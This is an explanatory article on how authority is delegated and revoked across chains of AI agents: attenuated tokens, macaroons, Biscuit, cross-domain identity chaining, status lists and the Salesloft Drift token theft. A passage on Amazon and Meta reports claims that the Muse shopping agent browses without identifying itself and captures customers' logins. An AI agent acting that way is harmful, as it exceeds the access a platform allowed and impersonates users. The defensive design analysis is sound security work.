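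These comparisons are easy because the draft defines only nine simple types of constraint. With a more powerful language, they can become impossible. Suppose a constraint could be any computer program that always gives an answer. Suppose also that the parent accepts a whole number *n* if another program, *P*, is still running after *n* steps, and that the child accepts every whole number. The bank can check any single number by running *P* for that many steps. But the child stays within the parent only if *P* never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

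A language can therefore make it impossible to compare two tokens even when each call is easy to judge. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem in their "delegation_chain" proposal and let the payment service rely on the authorization server's signature. That wouldn't work here because no server has seen the child token.

Anyone adding a constraint type to the draft's registry must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes and gives the same result in every implementation. The procedure must never accept a child that is wider than its parent, but it may refuse some that are narrower. The draft's own rules also refuse some narrower children. For example, the assistant might want a child that allows only the amounts €400, €650 and €700. All three are within the root's range, but the rules don't allow a list of values under a range, so the bank must refuse the token. The assistant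 can instead issue three children, each with one payee and one exact amount. This also avoids the unwanted pairings of payees and amounts described in the second section.

The bank must also refuse any credential containing a constraint type it doesn't recognize. Suppose the assistant replaces the €700 limit with a newer constraint called "matches_invoice". If the bank's software ignored that constraint, the payment agent could send any amount. Refusing is safer, but the assistant can't use a new type until the bank supports it.

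The rule applies only to constraints inside the "tools" object. The bank must ignore unknown claims elsewhere in the token. If a developer puts "max_total": 1750 next to the expiry time, the bank ignores the limit and returns no error.

### What the bank checks for each payment

To make the payment, the payment agent sends the chain together with a proof it has signed for this call:

```
{
  "jti": "(a new identifier)",
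  "iat": 1791538200,
  "aat_id": "child-c",
  "aat_tool": "pay_invoice",
  "hta": { "payee": "(C's IBAN)", "amount_eur": 700 }
}
```

The "hta" claim contains the arguments of the call, so this proof covers a payment's amount and payee, unlike the DPoP proofs described in the first section.

The bank then works through eight steps and refuses the payment at the first failure:

1. It confirms that the chain contains at least one token.
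2. It checks the size of the tokens and of the whole chain, and confirms that no token identifier appears twice.
3. It verifies the root token's signature with a key it trusts, then checks that the token has depth zero, no parent hash, valid dates and one set of tool permissions.
4. For each parent and child, it verifies the child's signature with the key in the parent. It then checks the depth, expiry, tools, constraints and parent hash.
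5. It confirms that the number of tokens fits the depth of the last one, called the leaf token.
6. It compares the requested tool and arguments with the leaf token.
7. It verifies the proof with the key in the leaf token. The proof must refer to this token, tool and set of arguments, and its time must be close to the bank's own clock. The draft recommends a tolerance of 30 seconds either way.
8. It allows the payment.

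None of these steps requires a call to the root issuer. But a copied proof stays usable for about 60 seconds, so for payments and other actions with lasting effects, the draft requires the bank to keep a record of the proofs it has accepted. A bank with several payment servers would normally have to share that record among them, so the check isn't fully self-contained. The record prevents reuse of a copied proof, but the payment agent can still sign a new proof and pay the same invoice twice.

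### Madden's objection

Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list on 15 June 2026. Neil Madden (2026) replied that he liked the idea but asked why the draft didn't simply use macaroons, older tokens that a holder can also narrow.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Anyone who has the key can recompute the tag, but nobody can work back from the tag to the key. The issuer uses its secret *K* to make the first tag, and each holder who adds a restriction uses the current tag as the key for the next:

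tag₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

tagᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(tagᵢ, new restriction)

If the assistant adds "Supplier C only", it passes on the new tag and keeps the old one to itself. The payment agent can't recover the old tag, so it can't remove the restriction. Madden calls this backtracking resistance and objected that Niyikiza's design lacks it. In that design, deriving a child token doesn't remove or invalidate the parent token. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending the root token back to an agent further up.

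The objection is relevant to Alice's chain because the payment agent receives the root token, with its three payees and €2,000 limit. Niyikiza replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an assistant often gives several agents different narrow tokens while continuing to use its own. The payment agent can't use the root token because it would need the assistant's private key to sign the proof. Niyikiza conceded that the design has no equivalent of the macaroon's property and that an attacker who steals a holder's key can use that holder's token until someone revokes it or it expires.

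The reply answers the objection as long as every party that acts on a token asks for the proof. If the assistant accepted a returned root token as a valid order without asking for the proof, Madden's attack could still work.

A thief who copies the payment agent's macaroon can use it without any key, whereas using a copied chain requires the payment agent's key. But the chain reveals more, because the payment agent's vendor can read the limits in every earlier token.

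Macaroons also require every service that checks them to know the issuer's secret *K* or to ask a service that does, and anyone who knows *K* can create new macaroons. This is acceptable inside one bank, but Niyikiza mainly wants the tokens to cross trust boundaries, where a service should be able to check a chain with only a public key.

### A second draft with the same claims

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) takes a very similar approach. Asor, who works for Attenu, published the first version in August and a revision in September, aiming to converge with Niyikiza's draft. The tokens use the same claims for depth and parent hash, but they are ordinary OAuth access tokens, so they have a "sub" claim that can name Alice. For each request, the payment agent signs a standard DPoP proof, which doesn't cover the payee or amount.

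A token instead expresses permissions as a list of scopes, such as "payments.create" or "payments.*", and a separate list of constraints. A missing constraint means no limit, so a child token must repeat or tighten every constraint its parent has. It may also constrain other arguments, which Niyikiza's rules forbid once the parent has constrained the tool.

The depth limit works differently in the two drafts. A "del_max_depth" of 3 permits three tokens in both of Asor's versions, because the last token's position, counting from zero, must be less than 3. In Niyikiza's current version, the position may equal 3, so the same value permits four tokens. Both drafts include a request to register this claim name in the same public registry. A service that applied the wrong rule would either refuse a valid chain or allow one hand-over too many.

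Asor's verification steps also leave two gaps. First, an agent can't stop further delegation by lowering the maximum chain length. Suppose the root allows five tokens and the assistant lowers the maximum to two in the payment agent's token. The payment agent can still add a third token that also states a maximum of two. The bank compares the chain's length only with the root's maximum, so it accepts the chain. Niyikiza's rules compare each token's depth with its parent's maximum, so a bank following them would refuse the third token.

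The second gap is more serious. The steps require a trusted key for the root's signature and valid signatures on all later tokens, but they don't restrict whose key can sign the later ones. A thief who copied the assistant's token could compute its hash, write a child containing his own key and sign the child with that key. The final proof would pass, because it covers only the key in the last token. Asor writes that a captured token is unusable without its private key, which suggests that only the parent's holder should be able to sign a child. An implementation can easily add this check, but the draft needs to specify it.

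### Chains of Biscuit blocks

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses Biscuit tokens for chains of several agents. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The first block sets the outer limits, and each agent that passes the token on appends a block. The limits are checks in a version of Datalog, a language for facts and logical rules. For the amount, they might be:

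```
first block:        check if amount($a), $a <= 200000;
assistant's block:  check if amount($a), $a <= 70000;
```

The amounts are in cents because Biscuit's Datalog has no decimal numbers. When the payment agent makes a call, the payment service runs the checks from every block and allows the payment only if they all pass. A later block with a €2,500 limit can't cancel the first block's €2,000 check, so the service doesn't need to compare the two constraints. Biscuit can therefore use a richer language than Niyikiza's draft allows.

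An attacker could use the richer language to write rules that keep the service's processor busy. Prakash limits the most powerful rules to 1,000 rounds of evaluation and recommends a simple profile that sets only a list of tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. That profile can't include Alice's list of payees, so she would need the next profile up, which can test whether a value is on a list.

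The protocol also gives short-lived agents an identity without registration. If the payment agent starts a helper for one invoice, it generates a key pair for the helper and uses the public key as the helper's name. But because the payment agent generated the private key, a signature made with that key can't prove which of them acted.

When the work is finished, the last agent can append a block that records the result and the cost. The block's signature shows which agent wrote it but not whether it is true.

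Prakash measured the protocol's overhead on a single Apple computer. Each delegation block added 340 to 380 bytes. Verifying a token with five delegations took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. The language model took almost all the rest. The cryptography therefore adds little data or time, but the tests don't measure how much time an agent saves by avoiding token exchange, because Prakash didn't test an OAuth server and ran even the network tests on one machine.

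The security test ran six attacks 100 times each: widening the scope, delegating too deeply, using an expired token, using the wrong key, leaving out the reason for a delegation, and altering a token. The protocol stopped all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed JSON Web Tokens stopped four of the six attacks. The test is a useful check that the software follows its own rules, but it is weaker evidence of security than the total suggests. Repeating an attack adds little when the software gives the same answer every time. The two attacks that got past the ordinary tokens were delegating too deeply and leaving out the reason, and those tokens have no rules against either. A compromised agent could also satisfy the protocol's requirement for a reason by writing anything.

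None of the attacks involved a thief using a stolen token before it expired. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent this and relies on the encrypted connection and similar protections.

| | Niyikiza | Asor | Prakash, with Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the service enforces narrowing | Compares each child with its parent | Compares each child with its parent | Runs the checks from every block |
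| If a later token omits a limit | Refuses the chain | Refuses the chain | Still applies the earlier limit |
| What the proof for each call covers | The tool and its arguments | The request's address and type | The token requires no such proof |
| Tokens or blocks allowed by a maximum depth of 3 | Four | Three | Four, not counting the final report |
| Canceling a token early | Outside the draft | Optional status lists | Optional list, not implemented |

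### Compared with token exchange

| | Token exchange | Narrowing by the holder |
|---|---|---|
| If the authorization server is down | No agent can pass on authority | Agents can use and narrow the tokens they have |
| Delay at each hop | A round trip to the server | A local signature |
| Control over hand-overs | The server can refuse each one | The issuer sets limits at the start |
| Canceling the authority | The server can refuse further exchanges | The service needs up-to-date revocation information, or the tokens must expire |
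| What the last agent sends | One token | The whole chain |

Letting the holder narrow a credential helps most when agents make many short calls, have poor connections or use services that can't reach the issuer. Alice would gain little from it, because the delay is small for three invoices and the payment agent has to reach the bank to pay anyone.

The authorization server would also be unable to refuse a hand-over. If the bank discovers a flaw in the payment agent, it can still refuse the payment as long as its payment service keeps a list of blocked keys, but a separate company that accepted the same chain would need a copy of that list.

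Neither method stops a token that is already in use unless the service checks whether it has been canceled. Niyikiza's draft leaves early cancellation to other specifications and recommends short lifetimes. The tokens are also large, typically 1 to 4 kilobytes each, so a chain can exceed the limits that web proxies set on request headers. Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body instead.

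A system can combine the two methods. For example, the assistant could get a new root token from the server for each task, then narrow it locally for short-lived helpers. Asor describes offline checking and an online delegation server as parts of one design, and suggests using the server when a whole chain must be cancelled immediately. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes such a server. As long as the server takes part in every hop, the parent hashes and nested limits are redundant, because it already has a record of what it granted.

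### Where the drafts stand

As of October 2026, the IETF had not adopted Niyikiza's draft, and the June version was still the latest. It expires on 17 December unless someone updates it. Asor's draft is also an individual submission and expires in March 2027. Niyikiza and Asor both work for companies in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Prakash (2026) has also submitted the Biscuit-based protocol, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, to the IETF as an informational document, which is not intended to become a standard. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes another format, in which a web request's header contains the chain and the service checks every link.

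Niyikiza calls the capability invariant novel, while the others build on well-tested techniques. An automated search for errors in its rules found none in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, but the formal verification is unfinished. The draft doesn't specify how an agent should send the chain to a service, so two companies implementing it today would have to agree on that themselves.

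## Delegating to an agent in another organization

In the chains described so far, the bank could trace every token back to its own authorization server. Suppose now that a separate payment company runs the payment agent and has an authorization server of its own. The chain has the same steps but crosses two company boundaries:

Alice → assistant (Alice's business) → payment agent (payment company) → payment service (bank)

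On Friday morning, the payment agent asks the bank to send €650 to Supplier B and presents a token signed by the payment company. The bank first has to decide whether to trust that company's key, because a valid signature proves only that someone with the matching private key signed the token.

The bank may also not recognize the names in the token, or may interpret them differently from the payment company. The payment company knows Alice as customer 5512, but the bank might use that number for somebody else. At one company, "payments:write" might allow an agent to prepare payments, while at the other it might allow the agent to send them.

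If the agent sends the money to the wrong account, responsibility could fall on the payment company, the developer of its software, or Alice, whose assistant gave the order. An agent identifier can show which software made the request, but contracts and the law determine who bears the loss.

### Identity chaining, step by step

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing OAuth procedures to deal with the keys and the names. They use the term trust domain for an area with its own authorization server, such as the bank or the payment company. The payment agent gets a grant from its own company's server and trades it for a token at the bank's:

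1. The payment agent finds the bank's authorization server, for example from information that the payment service publishes.
2. It sends its current token to the payment company's authorization server and requests a grant for the bank. This request is a token exchange.
3. The payment company's server checks its policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The payment agent presents the grant to the bank's authorization server.
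5. The bank's server verifies the signature with the payment company's public key, confirms that the grant is addressed to it, and works out which customer the grant refers to. If its policy allows, it issues an access token.
6. The payment agent uses this token to pay Supplier B.

Decoded, the grant might read:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.payment-company.example",
  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
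  "sub": "customer-5512",
  "exp": 1791536460,
  "scope": "payments:write"
}
```

The payment service never receives the grant, so only the bank's authorization server has to be configured with the outside companies to trust. Someone at the bank still has to approve the payment company beforehand. If the server can't identify the customer, it must refuse the request. The assistant can reach the payment company the same way, with a grant from a server that Alice's business uses.

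The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who stole a copy could use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest giving each grant a short lifetime (60 seconds in their example), limiting it to one use, and making the payment agent prove its identity to the bank's server. They also advise the bank not to issue a refresh token, which the payment agent could use to keep getting new access tokens from the bank after Alice had withdrawn her permission at the payment company.

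If an agent can't reach the bank's authorization server, or the bank doesn't want to register every agent at another company, the payment company's server can obtain the bank's token for the agent. The server can include the agent's public key in the grant, so that the bank ties the token to that key and requires proof of possession.

The IETF's steering group has approved the draft, according to Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). As of October 2026, the draft was awaiting final editing before publication as a Proposed Standard. According to the IETF's approval text, it has strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

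### What gets lost or translated on the way

Both authorization servers may add, remove or change claims, which Schwenkschuster and colleagues call claims transcription. A server may need to translate a username, because the same person can be "johndoe" in one domain and "doe.john" in the other. It may also leave out private information. In one of their examples, a financial institution tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but not her account type.

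For Alice, the changes might look like this:

| In the payment company's token | In the bank's token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 5512 | Account holder 88-4021 | The bank recognizes Alice |
| Premium subscription | Left out | No effect on the payment |
| The assistant as an earlier actor | Left out | The token no longer shows who called the payment agent |
| Three permitted suppliers | Left out | The payment agent can pay anyone |

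The last change breaks the attenuation rule. Under the draft, servers need to verify that the requested scopes are no more powerful than the original token's. But "payments:write" is the same scope with or without a list of suppliers, so this check wouldn't detect that the list is missing. The draft doesn't define a format for the claims that servers pass on, but it requires both sides to agree on what the claims mean and to keep their access controls consistent. The bank and the payment company therefore have to agree on which limits must carry over from one organization to the other.

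### Cross App Access

Under identity chaining, each company decides which connections to allow. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts the method so that an employer can control those connections centrally. Okta, which sells identity software, promotes this version as Cross App Access.

Suppose Alice's business has grown to thirty employees, who log in to the assistant and the payment company's software through one identity provider. If an employee connects the two with ordinary OAuth, the provider sees both logins but not the connection. Under Cross App Access, the assistant must first send the provider the employee's ID token, which it received at login, and request a grant addressed to the payment company's authorization server.

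The identity provider applies rules written by the business's administrator. It can refuse the request or allow fewer permissions than the assistant requested. The payment company's server then authenticates the assistant, checks that the grant was issued for it, and applies its own rules before issuing a token. The grant can also include RAR objects, so Alice's payees and amounts can reach the payment company if its software supports them.

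The employee doesn't see a consent screen at the payment company, which avoids one source of approval fatigue. According to SC Media, an agent can also start with a read-only token and request more access later without interrupting anyone. But a hijacked assistant could do the same, and only the administrator's rules and the payment company's would limit what it obtained.

The identity provider also can't control how long the payment company's token lasts. In an example from the draft, the grant expires after five minutes, but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours.

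The payment agent also can't reuse the grant at the bank, because each grant is valid only for the authorization server it names. The agent would need a new grant from an identity provider that the bank trusts for logins, and a bank that handles its customers' logins itself may not trust any. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the delegation chain into the next exchange, so the user doesn't have to log in again. The token is mainly for services that share an identity provider.

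Parecki and colleagues allow a request to include an actor token but don't specify how to process the token. If the assistant is one of several agents inside an office application, the grant identifies the application but not the agent, and there is no agreed way to add the agent. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token, which is the weakness that Chhaya's splicing attack exploits.

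As of October 2026, Cross App Access was still a working group draft, last revised in May. SC Media reports that 20 new integrations brought the number of early adopters to 25 companies, and that Cross App Access is now an official authorization extension of the Model Context Protocol. The article relies on an interview with Parecki, who has an interest in the method's success because he works for Okta and is the draft's first author. The adoption figure also doesn't show how many of the companies' customers use the feature.

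### Fixed context inside the bank

After the bank accepts the €650 payment, its internal services have to process it, perhaps with a fraud check and a ledger entry. Transaction tokens, another proposal from the OAuth working group, are designed for this stage. The bank exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived signed token that records the customer and details such as the payee and amount. The internal services pass it along unchanged. Because the token is signed, an attacker who takes over the fraud-checking service can't change the amount unnoticed.

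Identity chaining lets servers rewrite claims because the two companies use different names. The bank's internal services share one set of names, so the information in a transaction token can stay fixed. The token is valid only inside the bank's trust domain, and the payment agent never receives one.

### What an Agent2Agent message carries

The assistant also needs a way to tell the payment agent what to do. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for such messages. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents use A2A to list their abilities on "Agent Cards", accept tasks from one another and report progress. According to the paper, A2A's security guidance focuses on encrypted web connections and OAuth, and the protocol has no standard structure for a delegation chain.

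The assistant can therefore write "Alice has approved €650 for Supplier B" in a message, but that doesn't prove she did. The proof has to come from the token sent with the message, and A2A doesn't require that token to name Alice or list her suppliers.

Zou and colleagues propose a protocol suite to fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasize it. But a framework submitted to the IETF in March 2026 also concludes that an agent-to-agent transport protocol alone is not enough for delegation between trust domains.

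### Requirements for companies without an agreement

Identity chaining assumes that the bank already has some reason to trust the payment company's key. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, considers a harder case, in which the two companies have no agreement covering the interaction. The draft proposes no mechanism of its own, but lists ten requirements for one:

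| Requirement | What it would mean for Alice's payment |
|---|---|
| R1. Recursive attenuation | The bank can check from what it receives that no hop added authority |
| R2. Cross-organizational verification | The bank can check authority from a company with which it has no specific agreement |
| R3. No runtime callback | The bank doesn't have to contact the originating company before each payment |
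| R4. Proof of possession | Someone who copies the credential can't use it |
| R5. Principal binding | The bank can check that no agent replaced Alice's name with another |
| R6. Two-sided authorization | The agent may make payments, and Alice may use this account |
| R7. Revocation | The bank can check cancellations offline and refuses if its information is too old |
| R8. Audit | The companies can combine their tamper-evident records into one history |
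| R9. Existing protocols | The solution works with identity and messaging systems already in use |
| R10. Human approval | A person can be required to approve the exact payment, and the approval works once |

Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism gives the bank all of this. For example, token exchange doesn't let an outside company verify attenuation over an arbitrary number of hops. The locally narrowed tokens in the previous section come closer, because the bank can check the whole chain offline, but it still needs a root key it trusts.

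For R2, Reece separates obtaining a key from knowing whose key it is. The bank can download a key from a web address automatically, but a fraudster can also publish one under a name that resembles the payment company's. Somebody has to confirm at first contact that the key belongs to the real company, and Reece concedes that no mechanism removes this step. The bank would only have to do it once, because the company can sign each new key with its old one. IETF's *Layered Delegation Mapping* (2026) likewise describes R1 to R9 as requirements for organizations that share no operator, software environment or specific agreement. A bank might well want a contract anyway before it lets another company's agent move money, since verifying a key doesn't settle who pays for mistakes.

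R6 guards against a confused deputy, such as a payment agent that pays Alice's invoice from Bob's account. The agent also shouldn't inherit all of Alice's permissions at the bank, because anyone who took over the agent would then have them too.

R10 covers actions that need a person's decision at the last moment. Suppose Alice approves a payment of exactly €700 to Supplier C. An attacker sends the bank a request for €701 with her approval attached, and the bank refuses it. If the refusal used up her approval, she would have to approve the correct payment again, and the attacker could repeat this indefinitely. Under R10, an approval therefore counts as used only when the bank accepts the action.

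Each delegation must also carry the requirement for approval, so that no agent in the chain can drop it. The developers of EMILIA and OASNT reported that their systems meet other parts of R10 but not this one. Reece suggests that existing token formats may be unable to express this requirement. The evidence is weak because the developers assessed their own systems. Reece also claims that an implementation covers all ten requirements but gives no details.

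The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing. An IETF disclosure links a July 2026 patent filing by Reece to the section containing the requirements, so Reece may benefit financially if others adopt them.

Even a solution that met all ten would cover only authority that passes through the chain. If the payment agent also had Alice's bank password, it could log in as her and ignore her €2,000 limit, even though the delegation would still be valid.

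### When the operator widens the agent's authority

The payment company might buy the agent's software from a developer who designed it for payments of up to €5,000. To win larger customers, the company could raise the limit to €50,000 by changing a setting. Alice's grant still protects her if it reaches the bank intact, but a customer with a looser grant has less protection.

InterSAGE's answer is to put the limits into signed credentials in four stages: the developer, the operator (here the payment company), an endorsing body that the paper calls the GAR, and the running agent. If *C* is the set of actions that each stage permits, the rule is

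*C*runtime ⊆ *C*GAR ⊆ *C*operator ⊆ *C*developer

The payment company can lower the developer's €5,000 limit to €3,000 but can't raise it. If it changes its own settings to €50,000, a service that checks the signed credentials will still enforce the €5,000 limit in the developer's credential. Zou and colleagues contrast this with systems that enforce limits through policies checked while the agent runs, where a wrong setting can widen an agent's authority without anyone noticing.

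Each agent also has an identity card that lists its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. After a bad payment, the bank could tell whose software was involved and who was running it, which would help the bank decide whom to pursue.

The separation helps little if the payment company writes its own software, because the company then sets both limits. The bank also has to check the credentials and trust the developer's key. A developer who wants to sell to many operators has a reason to sign a generous limit. InterSAGE is a positioning paper and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

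### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

In October 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, from making purchases on its site. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine summarizes the dispute. Amazon says that Meta never requested access, that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details without Amazon's knowledge or consent. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms now require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, which Muse doesn't do.

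Keeping passwords away from the model is good practice, and the AIMS draft requires it for all credentials. But Meta's reply doesn't address the complaint about identification, because Muse is still impersonating the customer if it logs in with her details and browses as she would.

The text Amazon asks for is weak evidence because any program can send it. A signed request would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't oblige Amazon to let Muse in. A customer can permit Muse to act for her, but Amazon still decides which software may use its site. Identity chaining also lets the receiving server refuse a valid grant under its own policy. Cross App Access wouldn't settle the dispute either, because it depends on an identity provider that both services already trust, and shoppers normally log in to Amazon with an Amazon account.

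The opinion piece accepts that platforms may set their own rules, but objects that without a shared protocol, every developer has to build a separate arrangement for each platform, and a platform can deal with uncooperative agents only by detecting and blocking them.

Alice's bank may have less freedom to refuse than Amazon does. EU payment law gives customers the right to use licensed companies to initiate payments from their online accounts. If the payment company is licensed, the bank can't refuse to work with it just because the bank would rather deal with Alice directly.

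## Revoking a chain and tracing what it did

Suppose Alice learns on Friday morning that a thief has copied one of her agents' private keys. The thief can sign valid proofs, so the bank will accept his requests until the token expires or the bank learns that someone has canceled it. Authority can end in four ways:

| Method | What it stops | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token and everything derived from it | At the time written in the token |
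| Online check | Any token the server has canceled | At the next request |
| Cached status list | Any token marked as canceled and, if the bank checks the whole chain, its descendants | At the bank's next refresh |
| Replacing the root key | Every chain that starts with the old key, including other customers' chains | When each service stops trusting the old key |

Expiry needs no message to the bank, so it works even if every other system is down. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the last tokens in a chain, so that most authority ends by expiring.

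In an online check, a server confirms each request. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) routes every call through a delegation server, which must cancel a token within one second and all its descendants within five. These time limits are requirements in an individual draft, not measurements. The agents can't act while the server is down.

A status list lets the bank check tokens without calling the issuer about each one. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), which the IETF has approved for publication, specifies the format. The issuer publishes a signed list of token statuses, and each token contains the list's address and its own position in the list. The bank downloads the list and looks up tokens in its own copy. Until it downloads a new copy, it may accept a token that was canceled after the last download.

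If a thief copies the bank's root key, he can write root tokens for any customer and leave out the reference to a status list, so the bank needs to replace the key. Niyikiza recommends letting services trust several root keys at once, so that a bank can introduce a new key before it retires the old one. After a theft, though, the bank has to drop the old key immediately, and every agent needs a new root token before it can work again.

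### Exposure after a stolen key

Suppose Alice's agents use the locally narrowed tokens described earlier. The assistant's token lasts 60 minutes, the payment agent's lasts 5, and the bank refreshes its status list every minute. If *L* is the time left on the stolen token, *p* the time it takes to publish the cancellation and *r* the time between refreshes, the longest exposure after discovery is

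*E* = min(*L*, *p* + *r*)

In the worst case, the thief has just received a new token when somebody discovers the theft:

| Stolen key | Without the list | With the list, published at once | With the list, published after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent's | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Assistant's | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 11 minutes |

The status list matters most for the assistant's token. The payment agent's token may expire before anyone confirms the theft. Canceling the payment agent's token also takes preparation, because the assistant writes it without contacting the server and would need a position on a status list beforehand.

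The assistant's key is more dangerous because it can sign new child tokens. The thief can issue one to his own key that lasts until the assistant's token expires. The assistant chose a five-minute lifetime for the payment agent's token, but the root token doesn't require one that short. The thief can also leave out the status reference, which is optional. Canceling the assistant's token still stops him if the bank looks up every token in the chain, as Asor's procedure requires. If the bank looked up only the last token, it would find no reference to check.

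These figures hold only if the authorization server and the assistant stop issuing tokens for the stolen key. Otherwise, the thief can keep renewing access.

The token's other limits still apply to him. With the payment agent's token for Supplier C, he can send money only to Supplier C, up to €700 a call, so he gains nothing unless he controls Supplier C's account. He could still drain Alice's account by repeating the payment.

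### Cascading revocation

Suppose the assistant also has a separate grant for Alice's software bills:

```
root-friday (assistant, this week's invoices)
├── child-a (payment agent, Supplier A)
├── child-b (payment agent, Supplier B)
│   └── helper-b (helper, Supplier B)
└── child-c (payment agent, Supplier C)

root-software (assistant, software bills)
└── child-software (payment agent)
```

Under cascading revocation, which Niyikiza leaves to a companion document, canceling a token also cancels its descendants but not independent grants to the same agent. If Alice cancels "child-b" because Supplier B's goods arrived damaged, "helper-b" is canceled too, but the payments to the other suppliers can go ahead. If she cancels "root-friday", all the invoice tokens are canceled, but the software grant remains valid.

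When agents present the whole chain, the bank doesn't need to know which descendants exist. The helper can't use its token without also presenting "child-b", which the bank will find on the list. After a token exchange, the last agent presents only one token, so the server has to keep its own record of which token came from which. Sweeney's server keeps such a record and reports how many tokens each cancellation ended.

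The notice of cancellation shouldn't depend on agents to pass it along, because one compromised agent could block it for everyone further down the chain (Hasbini, *Delegation Without Escalation*, 2026, self-published). A bank that downloads the list of cancellations directly from the issuer avoids this problem.

Canceling one branch works when Alice changes her mind, but not when a thief has the payment agent's key. If she canceled only "child-b", the thief could still use the key with "child-a", "child-c" and "child-software". The bank has to cancel every token tied to the stolen key, across all tasks.

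A cancellation may also arrive while a payment is in progress. Sweeney requires the delegation server to return an error for any unfinished request that uses a canceled token. But if the server has already forwarded the request to the bank, the payment may go through even though the agent receives an error. The agent should check whether it did before trying again with a new token, or it could pay the invoice twice. The bank can reduce the risk of paying after a cancellation by checking the token's status again just before it releases the money. Once the bank has released the €650, revocation can't bring it back, and Alice has to ask for its return.

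### Long tasks and short tokens

Suppose Supplier C promises a corrected invoice within three days, and Alice wants the assistant to pay it when it arrives. A child token can't outlive its parent, so a chain that waits for the invoice would need a root token lasting three days. A thief could then use a stolen token for up to three days.

A server can instead store the long-term permission and issue a short-lived token when there is something to pay. When the invoice arrives, the assistant requests a five-minute token, and the server issues it only if Alice hasn't withdrawn her permission.

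In ordinary OAuth, the assistant would often hold a refresh token to get new access tokens. Hasbini argues that a 60-minute access token paired with a 90-day refresh token is effectively a 90-day credential, and that the refresh token should expire with the original delegation. The 90-day figure is right if nobody notices that the tokens were stolen. Once someone notices, the server can refuse the next refresh, which leaves the thief with at most 60 minutes of access.

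Sweeney would keep refresh tokens in a vault on the delegation server and give agents only tokens that last 15 minutes by default and an hour at most. A compromised agent then has no long-lived credential to leak. However, the vault holds many users' credentials, and an attacker who breaks into it could obtain all of them.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025, attackers stole many such tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites and connect to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. The attackers took the tokens from the vendor, so they didn't need to manipulate the chat agent.

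Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the company's own incident record. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give the account of Google's threat researchers, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose data the attackers stole, published a detailed timeline. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
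|---|---|
| March to June | The attackers access Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stores code. They later enter Drift's cloud environment and take customers' OAuth tokens. |
| 8 to 18 August | They use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |
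| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection. |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline. |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online. |

Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The larger number is an estimate of possible exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts.

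Revocation worked, but it came too late to protect the data. Cloudflare saw no activity from the attackers after 17 August, three days before Salesloft canceled the tokens. A status list that the service refreshed every minute would not have stopped the attackers, because nobody had revoked the tokens yet.

Short-lived tokens would have helped somewhat, because the attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and returned on several later days, so they would have had to keep getting new ones. But the final export took just over three minutes, so they could still have finished it with a five-minute token. Cloudflare has since started replacing the secrets for its connected services every week, but that might not have interrupted this attack, which lasted less than five days from the first login to the export.

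The response also shows how hard it is to decide what to cancel. Salesloft initially believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google later found that the attackers had used stolen email tokens on 9 August, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

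Some of the stolen data contained other credentials. Cloudflare searched the text of its stolen support tickets and found 104 of its own API tokens. It found no suspicious use of them but replaced them anyway. Canceling Drift's access couldn't disable these tokens, because they had been granted separately.

### Records that answer questions later

The attackers deleted the job they had used at the end of the export, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. An audit log should therefore be stored where the agent's credentials can't be used to change or delete it.

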